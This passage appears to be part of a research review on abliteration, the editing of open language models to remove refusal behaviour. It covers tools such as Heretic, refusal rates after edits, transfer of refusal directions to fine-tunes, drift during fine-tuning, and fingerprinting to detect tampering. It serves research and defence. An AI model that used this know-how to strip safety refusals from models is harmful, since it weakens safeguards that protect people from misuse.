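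Some community models work well. Young also tested eight public abliterated models, and four of them refused less than Young's own best version of the same original. On Qwen3.8 27B, a community release refused 1.4% of harmful prompts and Young's best version refused 14.0%. On Olmo 3.1 32B, the figures were 0.7% and 10.8%. Average ability scores for these four stayed within a point of the originals'. But readers can't tell from the model cards which edits succeeded, and until late 2025 they had little else to consult. In December 2025, Young wrote that nobody had systematically compared even the available tools.

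### How a quick check can mislead

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (November 2026) is useful here because it applied several kinds of check to the same edited models. Young edited the five pairs of older and newer models with Heretic, a tool that tries many versions of an edit to find one that produces few refusals without changing replies to harmless prompts much. Young then gave each edited model 972 harmful prompts that the search had not used, and WildGuard, a language model trained to judge replies, labelled the refusals. The study didn't test borrowed directions, so its results bear only on how reliable the checks are.

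Searching for stock phrases was unreliable for individual models. Across 42 edited models, the average refusal rate from keyword matching on the opening of each reply differed from the judge's by only half a point. For a single model, the two rates differed by 7 points on average, with keyword matching sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Over the full reply, keyword matching found 8.4 points more refusals than the judge did, because many edited models answer the question and add a disclaimer near the end. For the eight community releases, keyword matching found 22.9% refusals and the judge found 6.4%.

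Keyword matching can also miss refusals. Young cites an unreviewed report from a developer in which keywords found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts and a language model found more than 33. Editing a model seems to make keywords less trustworthy. Keywords and WildGuard agreed at 0.73 on the original models but only 0.39 on the edited ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Nobody labelled the replies by hand, so when keywords and the judge disagree, we can't be certain which is right. However, two different language models used as judges agreed at 0.82 on the edited models.

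Even if refusals are counted correctly, treating every other reply as harmful compliance overstates how often the models comply. Another classifier labelled as harmful only 75% of the larger edited models' replies that WildGuard had not labelled as refusals. The rest were presumably evasive, wrong or harmless.

Heretic's results also depend partly on chance, because its search makes random choices determined by a number called the seed. Young repeated the search with a second seed for two small Qwen models and five methods. The refusal rate changed significantly in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and at most 25.2. After one of the methods, the newer model kept 14.2 points more refusal than the older one with one seed, but the same amount with the other. Young estimates that the gap between two separately optimised edits must exceed about 26 points to stand out clearly from this variation,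 although the estimate comes from small models and may not hold for larger ones. A developer who removes one fixed direction avoids the random search but still has to choose prompts and a layer, which can also change the result.

The choice of test prompts can reverse a conclusion. After direction-based edits, Google's Gemma 4 31B kept 49.3 points more refusal than the older Gemma 2 27B on requests for malicious code, but 6.8 points less on four public sets of harmful prompts. A hobbyist who tested only one kind of request could honestly report either result.

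Removing a refusal direction can fail even when the direction comes from the model being edited. The unedited Gemma 4 31B refused 89.3% of the harmful prompts. After Young removed a difference-of-means direction, it refused 90.1%. Another method, which adjusts the weights without using a refusal direction, reduced the same model's refusals to 0.6%. Young didn't establish why the first edit failed. If a hobbyist had tried a borrowed direction on a fine-tune of this model and seen no effect, the borrowing probably wouldn't have been the cause.

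An edit that seems to work well in conversation can also have serious side effects. Gemma 4 is one of the models that rescale each layer's output, and Young tested a version of one method that corrects for this. The correction reduced refusal by another 19.9 points, but the model scored 21.4 points below the original on average across five ability tests, and 53 points below it on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. This version still met the study's limit on how much an edit could change the first token of harmless replies. Across the study, the first-token measure had almost no correlation with loss of ability, while a measure based on whole replies correlated more strongly. A screenshot of a polite answer would be even weaker evidence than the first-token measure.

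Most of the edits did much less damage. The average change in ability across the 42 models ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9.

### The controls that a sound test needs

A sound test needs three comparisons: the unedited derivative, the derivative with its own direction removed, and the derivative with a random direction removed. The following table uses invented refusal rates to show how these comparisons separate four situations that would look similar in a screenshot or a single refusal rate.

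| Version of the derivative | The direction transfers | The derivative hardly refused | The method fails | Almost any edit works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 80% | 12% | 80% | 80% |
| Borrowed direction removed | 12% | 10% | 75% | 12% |
| Own direction removed | 10% | 9% | 74% | 10% |
| Random direction removed | 79% | 12% | 79% | 18% |

The comparison with the unedited derivative is especially important for Hermes 3 because its developers deliberately removed refusals from its training data. That removal may account for much of a low refusal rate after the edit.

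The edit that removes the borrowed direction and the edit that removes the fine-tune's own direction should use the same method and the same number of attempts. If the tool searches at random, both should also use more than one seed.

Removing a random direction instead of r tests whether the drop in refusals is specific to r. In a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with r, so removing it leaves r almost untouched. If refusals fall anyway, refusal in that model is fragile, and less of the drop seen after removing the borrowed direction r can be attributed to r itself.

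A random direction is a fairly weak control, however. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so removing r may disturb the model more than removing a random vector simply because r carries more of the activation. A stricter control would use the difference in activations between two sets of harmless prompts, such as questions about cooking and questions about travel, chosen so that removing it changes the activations about as much as removing r does. A test of the adapter recipe would also add an unrelated weight difference of equal size as a control. It would then compare the adapter with projecting r out of the recipient directly, to show whether the leftover term matters in practice.

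The cards for Llama 3.1 8B and Hermes 3 contain none of this, apart from the single screenshot of the unedited Hermes.

Young also recommends that anyone auditing such edits use at least two seeds, prompts from more than one source, two automatic judges, and a test of the model's abilities. People should also read about 100 replies on which the judges disagree and 50 on which they agree, which would give a reasonable estimate of the judges' errors. None of this takes especially long. In Young's study, one direction-based search on a model of 22 to 32 billion parameters took a median of 18 minutes on a single GPU, so running a second seed takes little time compared with building a good fine-tune.

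### How common borrowing is

Nobody has counted how many models have had their refusals removed using a direction from another model. In a September 2026 census of the wider practice, 10a Labs found that at least 1,055 Hugging Face accounts had published models without safety behaviour by early March 2026, and 61% of these accounts had published just one. On average, other users compressed and republished each original 2.4 times.

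The census can't be broken down by where a direction came from. The repositories for 21% of the originals don't indicate any technique, and those for another 17% indicate abliteration but don't name a tool. Even a complete list of tools wouldn't show where the directions came from, since a developer can use the same tool to extract a direction from the model itself or from a relative. Finding out would require reading thousands of model cards, or comparing each model's weights with those of the instruct checkpoint and its abliterated copies.

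Borrowing has probably become less common among new models, because automated tools have removed much of the reason for it. Heretic appeared in November 2025 and accounted for 55.5% of that month's new originals and 54% of those in the first quarter of 2026. Production rose from about 89 new originals per month before its release to about 338 per month after it. 10a Labs describes the earlier workflow as loading a model, finding refusal directions in its activations and changing its weights, and says Heretic automates all of it. This description and Young's account of how the tool searches both imply that Heretic calculates directions separately for each model it edits. Neither states this outright, but it would be odd for such a tool to do otherwise.

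The default method in Heretic's newer version adjusts each weight matrix so that the outputs for harmful prompts become more like those for harmless ones, without using a refusal direction. When a hobbyist runs it on a community fine-tune, it fits the edit to that fine-tune instead of reusing a direction from the instruct model.

That leaves older models, ready-made adapters and merges. If one of the models combined in a merge was already abliterated, the merge can also inherit that edit without anyone applying a direction to it. The merges in the census most often involve Llama and Mistral models, but the census doesn't separate merges that inherited an edit from merges that lost their refusals in some other way.

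The label "uncensored" is a weak guide to a model's behaviour. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which 8,608 such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. They did not comply with about a quarter of the requests, even though their makers had set out to remove refusals.

### The dispute over hosting

Whether these edits work is somewhat relevant to the debate over who should host the edited models. Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026 that in July Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". The site's policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. How it applies to a model that has only had its refusals removed is less clear. In early October, Hugging Face took down a model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations, but it left up others with similar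 marketing and didn't answer questions about the difference.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the collection naturally attracts criminals. He accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thought that offering finished models to everyone was different. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, replied that abliteration only turns a model into "an answering machine". Andy Arditi, the lead researcher on the 2024 refusal paper, felt "a bit torn".

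Both sides are partly right, but the evidence suggests that removing individual models does little by itself. 10a Labs found that one account had published 936 compressed copies, about 11% of the total. The account and its models later disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies remained elsewhere. Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies, so the researchers argue that acting against the few accounts that republish most of the models would have more effect than acting against the many people who make them.

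An adapter that removes refusals doesn't fit easily under either approach. It's a small file that can't answer a question by itself, so a policy about what a model was designed to do may not cover it. If one adapter worked reliably across a whole family, hosting it could matter more than hosting any single edited model. The model cards from 2024 suggest this is possible for close relatives of Llama 3, but they don't include a refusal rate for any of those models.

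## How close the refusal directions of parent and derivative are

Checking whether a derivative's refusal direction still points the same way as the official model's is simpler than checking its refusal rate, and it can be done before anyone edits the derivative. If the two directions are nearly identical, removing one is nearly the same as removing the other.

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for two vectors u and v is

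cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) from the earlier example have a cosine of 0.96, which is an angle of about 16 degrees.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated vectors almost always have a cosine near zero. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports cosines below 0.05 in absolute value between refusal directions and random vectors in a Llama model and a Qwen model. In the same models, the refusal direction and a direction for the model's persona have cosines of −0.18 and −0.28. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far larger than expected by chance, but two directions with different meanings can have a cosine of about that magnitude.

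### Popular derivatives of seven chat models

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, compared the refusal directions of seven models with those of popular derivatives. They wanted a way to trace a model's origin, so that developers could show that someone else's product was built on their weights. They call the seven parents base models, but the repositories they list hold the official chat versions, so the comparison is relevant to using a chat model's refusal direction on its fine-tunes.

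They ran each model on about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts and took the difference between the average activations at the last token, as Arditi and colleagues did. But they then scaled each layer's difference to length 1, averaged these vectors over the middle 90% of the layers instead of selecting one layer, and scaled the result to length 1 again. They call the resulting vector the model's fingerprint. They chose the derivatives with the most likes on Hugging Face.

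| Kind of derivative | Lowest cosine with parent | Highest cosine with parent | Average over seven parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | 0.966 (Falcon 40B) | 0.993 (Mixtral 8x7B) | 0.985 |
| Adapter | 0.795 (Mixtral 8x7B) | 0.961 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.904 |
| Full fine-tune | 0.681 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 0.934 (Mixtral 8x7B) | 0.845 |
| Merge | 0.669 (Falcon 40B) | 0.785 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 0.724 |

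Xu and Sheng overstate how similar the directions are. They write in one place that the cosine similarity for standard derivatives exceeds 0.80, and in another that it stays above 0.9 under fine-tuning and quantisation. But 10 of their 28 cosines are below 0.80, including those of all seven merges, and four of the seven full fine-tunes are below 0.9.

They also rank the four kinds of derivative in the order of the table, which is right on average but not for every parent. Mixtral's full fine-tune is much closer to its parent than its adapter is (0.934 against 0.795). For both Llama 3.1 models, the merge is closer than the fine-tune. Each figure seems to describe a single derivative, because the four for Llama 3.1 8B nearly match those in a second table, where Xu and Sheng name the models. With one model per cell, the differences between parents may just reflect which fine-tune was popular.

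The Llama 3.1 8B fine-tune, with a cosine similarity of 0.730, shows how far a derivative's refusal direction can move from its parent's. It is a medical model, probably the one described in Tsinghua C3I's *Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical*, though Xu and Sheng list it under another account. Its developers trained it on 410,000 medical instructions and more than 100,000 preference examples, which are pairs of answers where one is better. A copy of the model card, Tsinghua C3I's *UltraMedical*, lists Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the starting point, so the model inherited Meta's safety training. Heavy training on a subject that has little to do with refusal still turned its refusal direction by 43 degrees.

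These cosines have two limits as a guide to whether the parent's direction will work on a derivative. First, averaging over layers can hide large differences. If fine-tuning pushes each layer's direction a different way, the changes partly cancel in the average, and the fingerprints look more alike than the directions in any single layer. This matters because an editor usually removes a direction from one layer. Second, a cosine ignores length. A fine-tune can keep the parent's direction almost exactly while the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along it becomes very small, and such a model might hardly refuse at all.

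The choice of prompts also matters. Xu and Sheng found that 500 prompts gave nearly the same fingerprint as the full 10,000, with a cosine above 0.98. Estimates from fewer prompts and single layers are noisier. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) recomputed refusal directions from random resamples of 256 prompt pairs. The cosines mostly stayed above 0.9 but fell to 0.7–0.8 in the early and middle layers of their Qwen3 8B models. In those layers, a cosine of 0.75 between parent and child would therefore mean little if the two directions were computed from different prompts. Running the same prompts through both models, as Xu and Sheng seem to have done, should remove much of this noise.

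### The pruned and the distilled Llama

Xu and Sheng also compared six derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B with one another. A pruned model and a distilled one stand out, with cosines of 0.295 and 0.568 with the 4-bit copy of the chat model. Using the copy rather than the parent probably makes little difference, because for the other derivatives the cosines with the copy and with the parent differ by at most 0.011.

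Xu and Sheng blame the modifications themselves. They write that pruning removes a lot of information from the parameters, and that distillation transfers knowledge without preserving the original parameters. The developers' descriptions suggest a different explanation, that neither model was derived from the chat version.

Neural Magic made the pruned model from the Llama 3.1 8B base model by setting two of every four weights to zero, then trained it on 13 billion tokens to recover the lost accuracy (*Sparse-Llama-3.1-8B-2of4*, 2024). This kind of pruning keeps every layer and the full width of the residual stream. Red Hat (2025), which later bought Neural Magic, describes the model as a foundation for fine-tuning and instruction alignment. Nobody had yet trained it to refuse, so one would expect a low cosine between its refusal direction and that of Meta's chat model even without pruning.

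The distilled model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek lists its starting point as the Llama 3.1 8B base model, although Nvidia names the Instruct version on its hosting page, *deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b*. DeepSeek is the better authority on its own model, and its table distinguishes base from Instruct models, listing Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the starting point for the 70B version. So the 8B model did start from Llama's weights, contrary to Xu and Sheng's explanation, and the 0.568 is best read as a figure for a sibling of the Instruct model.

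Xu and Sheng say they selected derivatives by number of likes as of September 2024, but Neural Magic released the pruned model in November 2024 and DeepSeek released its model in January 2025. They must have added at least these two by some other rule.

Du and colleagues also report that the refusal direction of the Llama 3.1 8B base model has a very low cosine similarity with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT, while the three models' truth directions are very similar. Part of the difference in refusal directions could come from how they were selected. The best direction came from layer 11 in all three models, but from the fourth-last token in the base model, the second-last in Tulu and the last in Instruct, and vectors from different positions can differ even within one model. However, the base direction also transferred poorly in Gemma 2 9B, where the base and chat directions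 came from the same layer and token position. Adding the base direction to the chat model on harmless prompts raised refusals only from 2% to 9%, while the chat model's own direction raised them to 75%.

The six Llama derivatives show another pattern that Xu and Sheng don't discuss. If two derivatives have moved away from the chat model in unrelated ways, the cosine between their refusal directions should be about the product of their cosines with the chat model's direction. The results below use the 4-bit copy in place of the chat model.

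| Pair of derivatives | Expected if the changes are unrelated | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter and medical fine-tune | 0.69 | 0.688 |
| Adapter and merge | 0.73 | 0.726 |
| Medical fine-tune and merge | 0.56 | 0.775 |
| Medical fine-tune and distilled model | 0.41 | 0.631 |
| Pruned and distilled models | 0.17 | 0.333 |

The lightly changed adapter fits the assumption almost exactly. The other pairs are clearly more alike than it predicts, so these models have moved partly in the same direction. One possible reason is that further training moves a chat model part of the way back toward its base model, where the pruned and distilled models started. Another is that all of them respond less strongly to the chat format than Meta's model does. One model of each kind is too few to tell which explanation is right, but the change in a refusal direction does not appear to be just random noise.

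### Tracing models and detecting tampering

Fingerprints from separate families are nearly orthogonal. Xu and Sheng compared eight independently trained models of about 7 billion parameters, and the cosine between every pair of fingerprints was between −0.018 and 0.031. The mean absolute cosine was 0.012, about what random 4,096-dimensional vectors would give. Despite the shared name, the fingerprints of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 have a cosine of only 0.007, which fits their separate pretraining.

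These values near zero don't show that the models understand harm differently. They mostly reflect the unrelated coordinates of separately pretrained models.

In a larger test, Xu and Sheng assigned each of 76 derivatives from six families to the family with the most similar fingerprint, and all 76 assignments were correct. The task was probably made easier by the fact that several of the parents have residual streams of different widths. Gemma 2B's is 2,048 numbers wide, Phi-3-mini's 3,072 and Qwen2.5 7B's 3,584, so width alone would identify a derivative of any of these. Xu and Sheng don't explain how they compared vectors of different lengths, either in this test or in the comparison of eight models, where Qwen2.5 is narrower than Llama 3.1.

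The refusal direction also doesn't seem to be uniquely good at identifying a derivative's family. On 48 of the derivatives, HuRef, which compares weights, and REEF, which compares internal activations, also identified the right family every time. Any vector that depends on the family's coordinates might do equally well, including one for the difference between questions about cooking and travel. Perfect identification is therefore further evidence that derivatives keep their parent's coordinates, but much weaker evidence that they keep its way of refusing, since a cosine of 0.3 is enough to pick the right family out of six.

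All of this requires access to the model's weights. To let outsiders check a private model, Xu and Sheng propose compressing its fingerprint vector into a 512-bit code, where each bit records which side of a random plane the vector lies on. The owner would publish the code with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the code came from the model without revealing the weights. They describe this part as a theoretical framework and expect it to be hard to build for large models.

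They also suggest that a fingerprint could reveal tampering. They tested two Llama 3 8B models with refusals removed, one of them FailSpy's abliterated copy, and found cosine similarities of 0.475 and 0.502. They interpret a drop to about 0.5 as a sign that someone has interfered with a model's safety, and think the remaining similarity still identifies its family.

It isn't clear which parent model Xu and Sheng compared the two models' fingerprints with. Their list of parents includes Llama 3.1 but not Llama 3. If they used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, part of the drop comes from Meta's changes between the two releases.

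It may also seem odd that an abliterated model has any similarity left, since the edit is supposed to remove the refusal direction completely. The averaging over layers offers an explanation. Suppose that the original fingerprint has a cosine of a with the single direction that the editor removed. After a complete edit, the cosine between the old and new fingerprints would be roughly

√(1 − a²)

For a result of 0.475, a would have to be 0.88, which is plausible for a direction from one layer and an average over many. The remaining similarity may then be only the part of the fingerprint that the edit did not change. This calculation is only a rough check because it ignores the separate scaling of each layer and any change between releases.

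A low cosine is an unreliable test for tampering. The distilled Llama scored 0.568 and the pruned one 0.295, although their developers hadn't set out to remove any refusals. Two of the seven merges scored below 0.7. A platform that flagged every model below 0.6 would catch the two jailbroken models but also flag the ones from DeepSeek and Neural Magic. Two tampered models are also too few to set a threshold, and Xu and Sheng acknowledge that they haven't tested their method against someone who deliberately changes the fingerprint.

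### What an angle costs

A cosine of 0.9 sounds close to 1, but it leaves more of the refusal signal in place than one might think. Let d be the derivative's own refusal direction and b the borrowed one, both of length 1, with a cosine of c. Suppose that the derivative's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts differ by a gap of size G along d. Ablating b changes this gap from Gd to

Gd − Gcb

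To see how much of the new gap still lies along d, take the dot product with d. Since d·d = 1 and b·d = c, the result is

G − Gc² = G(1 − c²)

The edit therefore leaves a share of 1 − c² of the original gap along the derivative's own direction, d. Subtracting b also shifts the activations slightly at a right angle to d, so the total length of what remains is G√(1 − c²), the larger measure used in the earlier examples. For the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the remainder has length 0.28, but its component along d is only about 0.08.

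The following table applies both formulas to cosines like those Xu and Sheng measured. The last three columns are calculations, not experimental results.

| Example | Cosine c | Angle | Gap left along own direction, 1 − c² | Total length left, √(1 − c²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | 0.98 | 11° | 4% | 20% |
| Typical adapter | 0.90 | 26° | 19% | 44% |
| Medical fine-tune or typical merge | 0.73 | 43° | 47% | 68% |
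| Distilled Llama | 0.57 | 55° | 68% | 82% |
| Pruned Llama | 0.30 | 73° | 91% | 95% |
| Unrelated model | 0.00 | 90° | 100% | 100% |

If the two directions differ by only a few degrees, removing the parent's leaves little of the gap, because the fraction left, 1 − c², grows with the square of a small angle. At larger angles it rises quickly. For the medical fine-tune, removing Meta's direction would leave almost half of the gap, even though the cosine of 0.73 is about 47 times as large as a typical value for random vectors.

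The model's behaviour need not follow these percentages, because refusal isn't proportional to the gap. Later layers apply nonlinear functions, and the model then either begins its reply with an apology or doesn't. Cutting the signal to 47% of its usual strength could stop nearly every refusal if refusal needs 60%, but could seem to do nothing if 30% is enough.

Ablation also acts at every layer, while the formula describes the gap at a single point. Weakening the signal early can prevent later layers from building it up, so the final gap may be smaller than 1 − c² suggests. But later layers might restore some of the signal along directions that the edit doesn't touch.

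A more basic problem is that the gap between harmful and harmless prompts contains more than refusal. The prompts also differ in subject and tone, and fine-tuning can change how strongly a model responds to those. Suppose a derivative's gap has a length of 5 along the borrowed direction and 4.7 along a perpendicular direction. The cosine between the borrowed direction and the derivative's own is then 0.73. The perpendicular part might only track the subject of the request, for example because a medical model has become more sensitive to talk of poisons. Removing the borrowed direction would then remove everything that drives refusal. But if the perpendicular part is what drives refusal, removing the borrowed direction does nothing to stop it. Because the cosine is the same in both cases, only an experiment on the model's replies can distinguish them.

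The calculation is most useful at the two ends of the table, but most fine-tunes and merges are in between. At a similarity of 0.98, a borrowed direction is unlikely to work much worse than the model's own. At a similarity near zero, the edit leaves the gap intact, so any drop in refusals must have another cause.

### How the direction drifts during fine-tuning

Xu and Sheng compared finished models, so their figures don't show when a direction changes. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) followed the change during training in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*. (They are not the Du and colleagues who compared base and chat models.) They fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on ordinary data consisting of 6,659 worked reasoning problems and 10,000 general instructions. They trained small adapters on the attention matrices for ten passes through the data. At several checkpoints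 they recomputed the refusal direction in every layer and measured its cosine with the original.

The direction drifted in all three models, sharply in the first epoch and much less over the last five. Du, Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because the training error is high at first, which causes large changes to the weights. A borrowed direction probably still becomes less reliable with longer training, as predicted earlier, but much of the change may happen in the first pass through the data. A short fine-tune may therefore have less of an advantage over a long one than the difference in length suggests.

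In the two Llama models the drift grew with depth, while in Qwen2 it was larger in the middle layers, although the deep layers also changed a lot. This could matter for borrowing, because directions that work well usually come from the middle of a model. Du and colleagues, for example, selected layer 11 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 13 of 24 in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and layer 23 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B. An average over all layers may therefore understate how well a middle-layer direction survives fine-tuning in Llama and overstate it in Qwen2.

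As the direction drifted, the models became easier to misuse. Du, Fan and colleagues tested them with two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak, and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrase. Success rates rose from 6% to 61% for Llama 2, from 6% to 71% for Llama 3 and from 19% to 69% for Qwen2. When a language model scored the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful), the scores also rose, but unevenly. For Llama 3, the average rose from 1.11 to 2.64 on one set of plain requests and from 1.00 to 4.76 on one set of jailbreaks. A fine-tune like this may still refuse many direct requests, leaving some refusal behavior for a borrowed direction to remove.

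To test whether the drift causes the loss of refusals, Du, Fan and colleagues tried to prevent it. Their method, ProCon (short for projection constraint), first records how far each training example's activations extend along the original refusal direction r, in every layer and at every token of the answer. During fine-tuning it adds a penalty whenever that amount changes:

total loss = ordinary loss + α × sum of |r·x_now − r·x_start|

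The number α sets the strength of the penalty. In the running example with r = (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (4, 7) extends 8 along r. If training moves it to (5, 7.5), it extends 9, and the penalty is α × 1. If training moves it to (8, 4), it has moved further but still extends 8, so there is no penalty. Training can therefore change activations in directions perpendicular to r without penalty.

One version used a light penalty throughout training. Another used a strong penalty for the first few epochs, followed by ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning. A third combined the strong early penalty with 1,000 examples about safety. The table gives average attack success rates.

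| Chat model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Light penalty throughout | Strong penalty early | Strong early penalty and safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% | 17.6% |

The penalty preserved many refusals with almost no loss of the reasoning skills that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Llama 2 solved 66.0% of the test problems after ordinary fine-tuning and 66.4% with the strong early penalty. The refusal directions also stayed closer to the originals, especially in the deep layers. Constraining every layer worked better than constraining only the last, which lowered Llama 2's rate to 48.3%.

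The early penalty is the most interesting version because it ends before the main fine-tuning begins. About four epochs were enough for the Llama models, while Qwen2 needed around sixteen. The models then went through the same ten unconstrained epochs as before and still kept more of their refusals. The extra training time can't explain this, because longer ordinary fine-tuning made the models less safe.

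Du, Fan and colleagues conclude that drift is one of the main causes of the loss of refusals. Their results fit that but don't quite prove it. They didn't apply an equally strong penalty along a random direction, which would have shown whether r is special or whether almost any early restraint would help. On Llama 3, a rival method called SWAT did better than the strong early penalty, with a success rate of 31.4%. SWAT only controls which parts of the network learn first and doesn't use a refusal direction. The safety examples also account for some of the best results. On Llama 2, these examples lowered the rate to 35.3% without any penalty, and the researchers don't report that comparison for the other two models.

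The penalty also constrains the refusal direction only indirectly. It fixes how far activations extend along the old direction, r, but the gap between harmful and harmless prompts can still grow perpendicular to r. If the gap starts as (3, 4) and training adds (−4, 3), the gap still extends 5 along r, but its cosine with r falls to 0.71. In practice the cosines did rise toward 1, so something about the training kept the perpendicular growth small. Ordinary fine-tuning data are also nearly all harmless, so the penalty mostly controls the harmless average, one of the two averages that define the direction. This may be why adding safety examples, which cover harmful prompts, reduced the drift further.

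Because drift in the refusal direction is linked to lost refusals, the fine-tunes whose directions have moved furthest may often be the ones that already refuse least. A low refusal rate after the edit is therefore especially hard to interpret in these models, where the borrowed direction fits worst.

The kind of training matters as well as the amount. Nguyen and colleagues trained three versions of each of three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B). One version learned to imitate good answers, another learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and the third learned to write out its reasoning about whether a request was safe before answering. The training data overlapped heavily, though the version trained on pairs used a smaller set.

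In all three families, the siblings' refusal directions diverged from the base model's and from one another. The directions of the two siblings that do not reason about safety remained more similar to each other than to that of the sibling that does. In Gemma, all three directions partly reconverged in layers 13 to 21, and the cosine similarity between the first two then fell slowly from 0.8 to 0.72 in the late layers. In Qwen, only the first two reconverged, and Llama's siblings reconverged the least. A community model trained to reason before it answers may therefore be a poor match for an official model without such training, even if both started from the same weights and were trained on much the same harmful requests.

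## Whether the direction still controls refusal after fine-tuning

Comparing angles shows how far a refusal direction has turned, but not whether the parent's direction still has any effect. That direction can matter in a fine-tune in three ways. It may still be readable, meaning harmful and harmless requests still differ along it. It may still track refusal, meaning the model refuses more often when the activation along it is larger. Or it may still control refusal, meaning the model refuses less when it is removed.

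A refusal direction can be readable in a model's activations without controlling whether the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues could read a chat model's refusal direction in its base model, which hardly refuses anything. Abliteration only works if the direction controls refusal, but most research on fine-tunes measures whether the direction is readable or tracks refusal, probably because that takes less work than editing models and judging their replies.

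### Frozen probes on 138 fine-tunes

The largest study of this kind is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), in which Cao, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned eight official chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. Three of the datasets (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca) contain general or coding instructions with answers, and the other two contain math problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA). They trained adapters for each combination of model and dataset with three random seeds, which gave 120 models, and fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on the instruction datasets, which gave another 18. All 138 were fine-tuned from chat models, like many community fine-tunes, though each was trained on only 1,600 examples.

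The researchers fitted linear probes to each original chat model. A linear probe is a classifier that gives an activation x the score w·x + b and labels the request harmful if the score is high enough. They then applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tunes. This closely matches the question about borrowed directions because it tests whether the original direction still works, while a newly fitted probe could succeed by finding a new one.

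They measured how well a probe separates the two kinds of request with

d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / spread of the scores

and divided the fine-tune's d′ by the original model's. They call the result retention, and a value of 1 means that nothing was lost.

They took these measurements at the request's last token, when the model has just read the whole request, and at the chat template's last token, when it computes the first word of its answer. The template is a fixed series of tokens that the model's software wraps around each request to end the user's turn and open the reply.

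Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points in 84 of the 138 fine-tunes, and the researchers count these as having weakened refusal. The table shows median retention.

| Readout | Refusal held | Refusal weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe, request's last token | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Frozen probe, template's last token | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Newly fitted probe, template's last token | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Original refusal direction, template's last token | 0.88 | 0.43 |
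| Frozen probe for request length, template's last token | 0.72 | 0.58 |

At the request's last token, retention stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in every fine-tune, including a Ministral model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the template's last token, retention fell sharply in fine-tunes whose refusal had weakened. The scores of harmful requests moved toward those of harmless requests, which stayed where they were.

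d′ fell in the fine-tunes with weakened refusal because the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 0.53 times its original size, and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30. For example, if harmful requests score 10 on average in the original model and harmless ones score 0, with a spread of 2, d′ is 5. After fine-tuning, the gap would be 5.3 and the spread 2.6, so d′ would be about 2.04. That is 41% of the original and close to the measured median.

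The direction still separated harmful from harmless requests. Given one of each, the frozen probe scored the harmful one higher at least 98.1% of the time in every fine-tune. But many harmful requests now scored too low for the original threshold, which missed a median of 39% of them in the fine-tunes where refusal had weakened.

### Recognising harm and preparing to refuse

The template's last token matters most for borrowed directions because people usually extract them there. Cao and colleagues also computed the difference of means at that token, as Arditi and colleagues do. In fine-tunes whose refusal had weakened, this direction kept a median of 0.43 of its separation. The same calculation at the request's last token gives what Zhao and colleagues (2025) called a harmfulness direction, which kept 1.01 of its separation in both groups. A harmfulness direction could therefore seem to transfer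 perfectly to a fine-tune that had lost most of its refusals.

OR-Bench-Hard provides further evidence that the two positions carry different information. It is a set of harmless requests that look harmful and that chat models tend to refuse. In the original models, the probe at the template's last token flagged 47% to 83% of these requests, while the probe at the request's last token flagged 1% to 6%. So the later signal resembles a tendency to refuse, and the earlier one is closer to whether the request is actually harmful.

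The earlier probe, however, flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from sources that the researchers hadn't used to fit it, so part of its near-perfect score on their own requests must come from differences in style between the harmful and harmless sets. On the new sources, its median retention also fell to 0.84 where refusal had weakened, compared with 0.46 at the template's last token. The two positions still differ, but the claim that fine-tuning leaves the recognition of harm intact is a little too strong.

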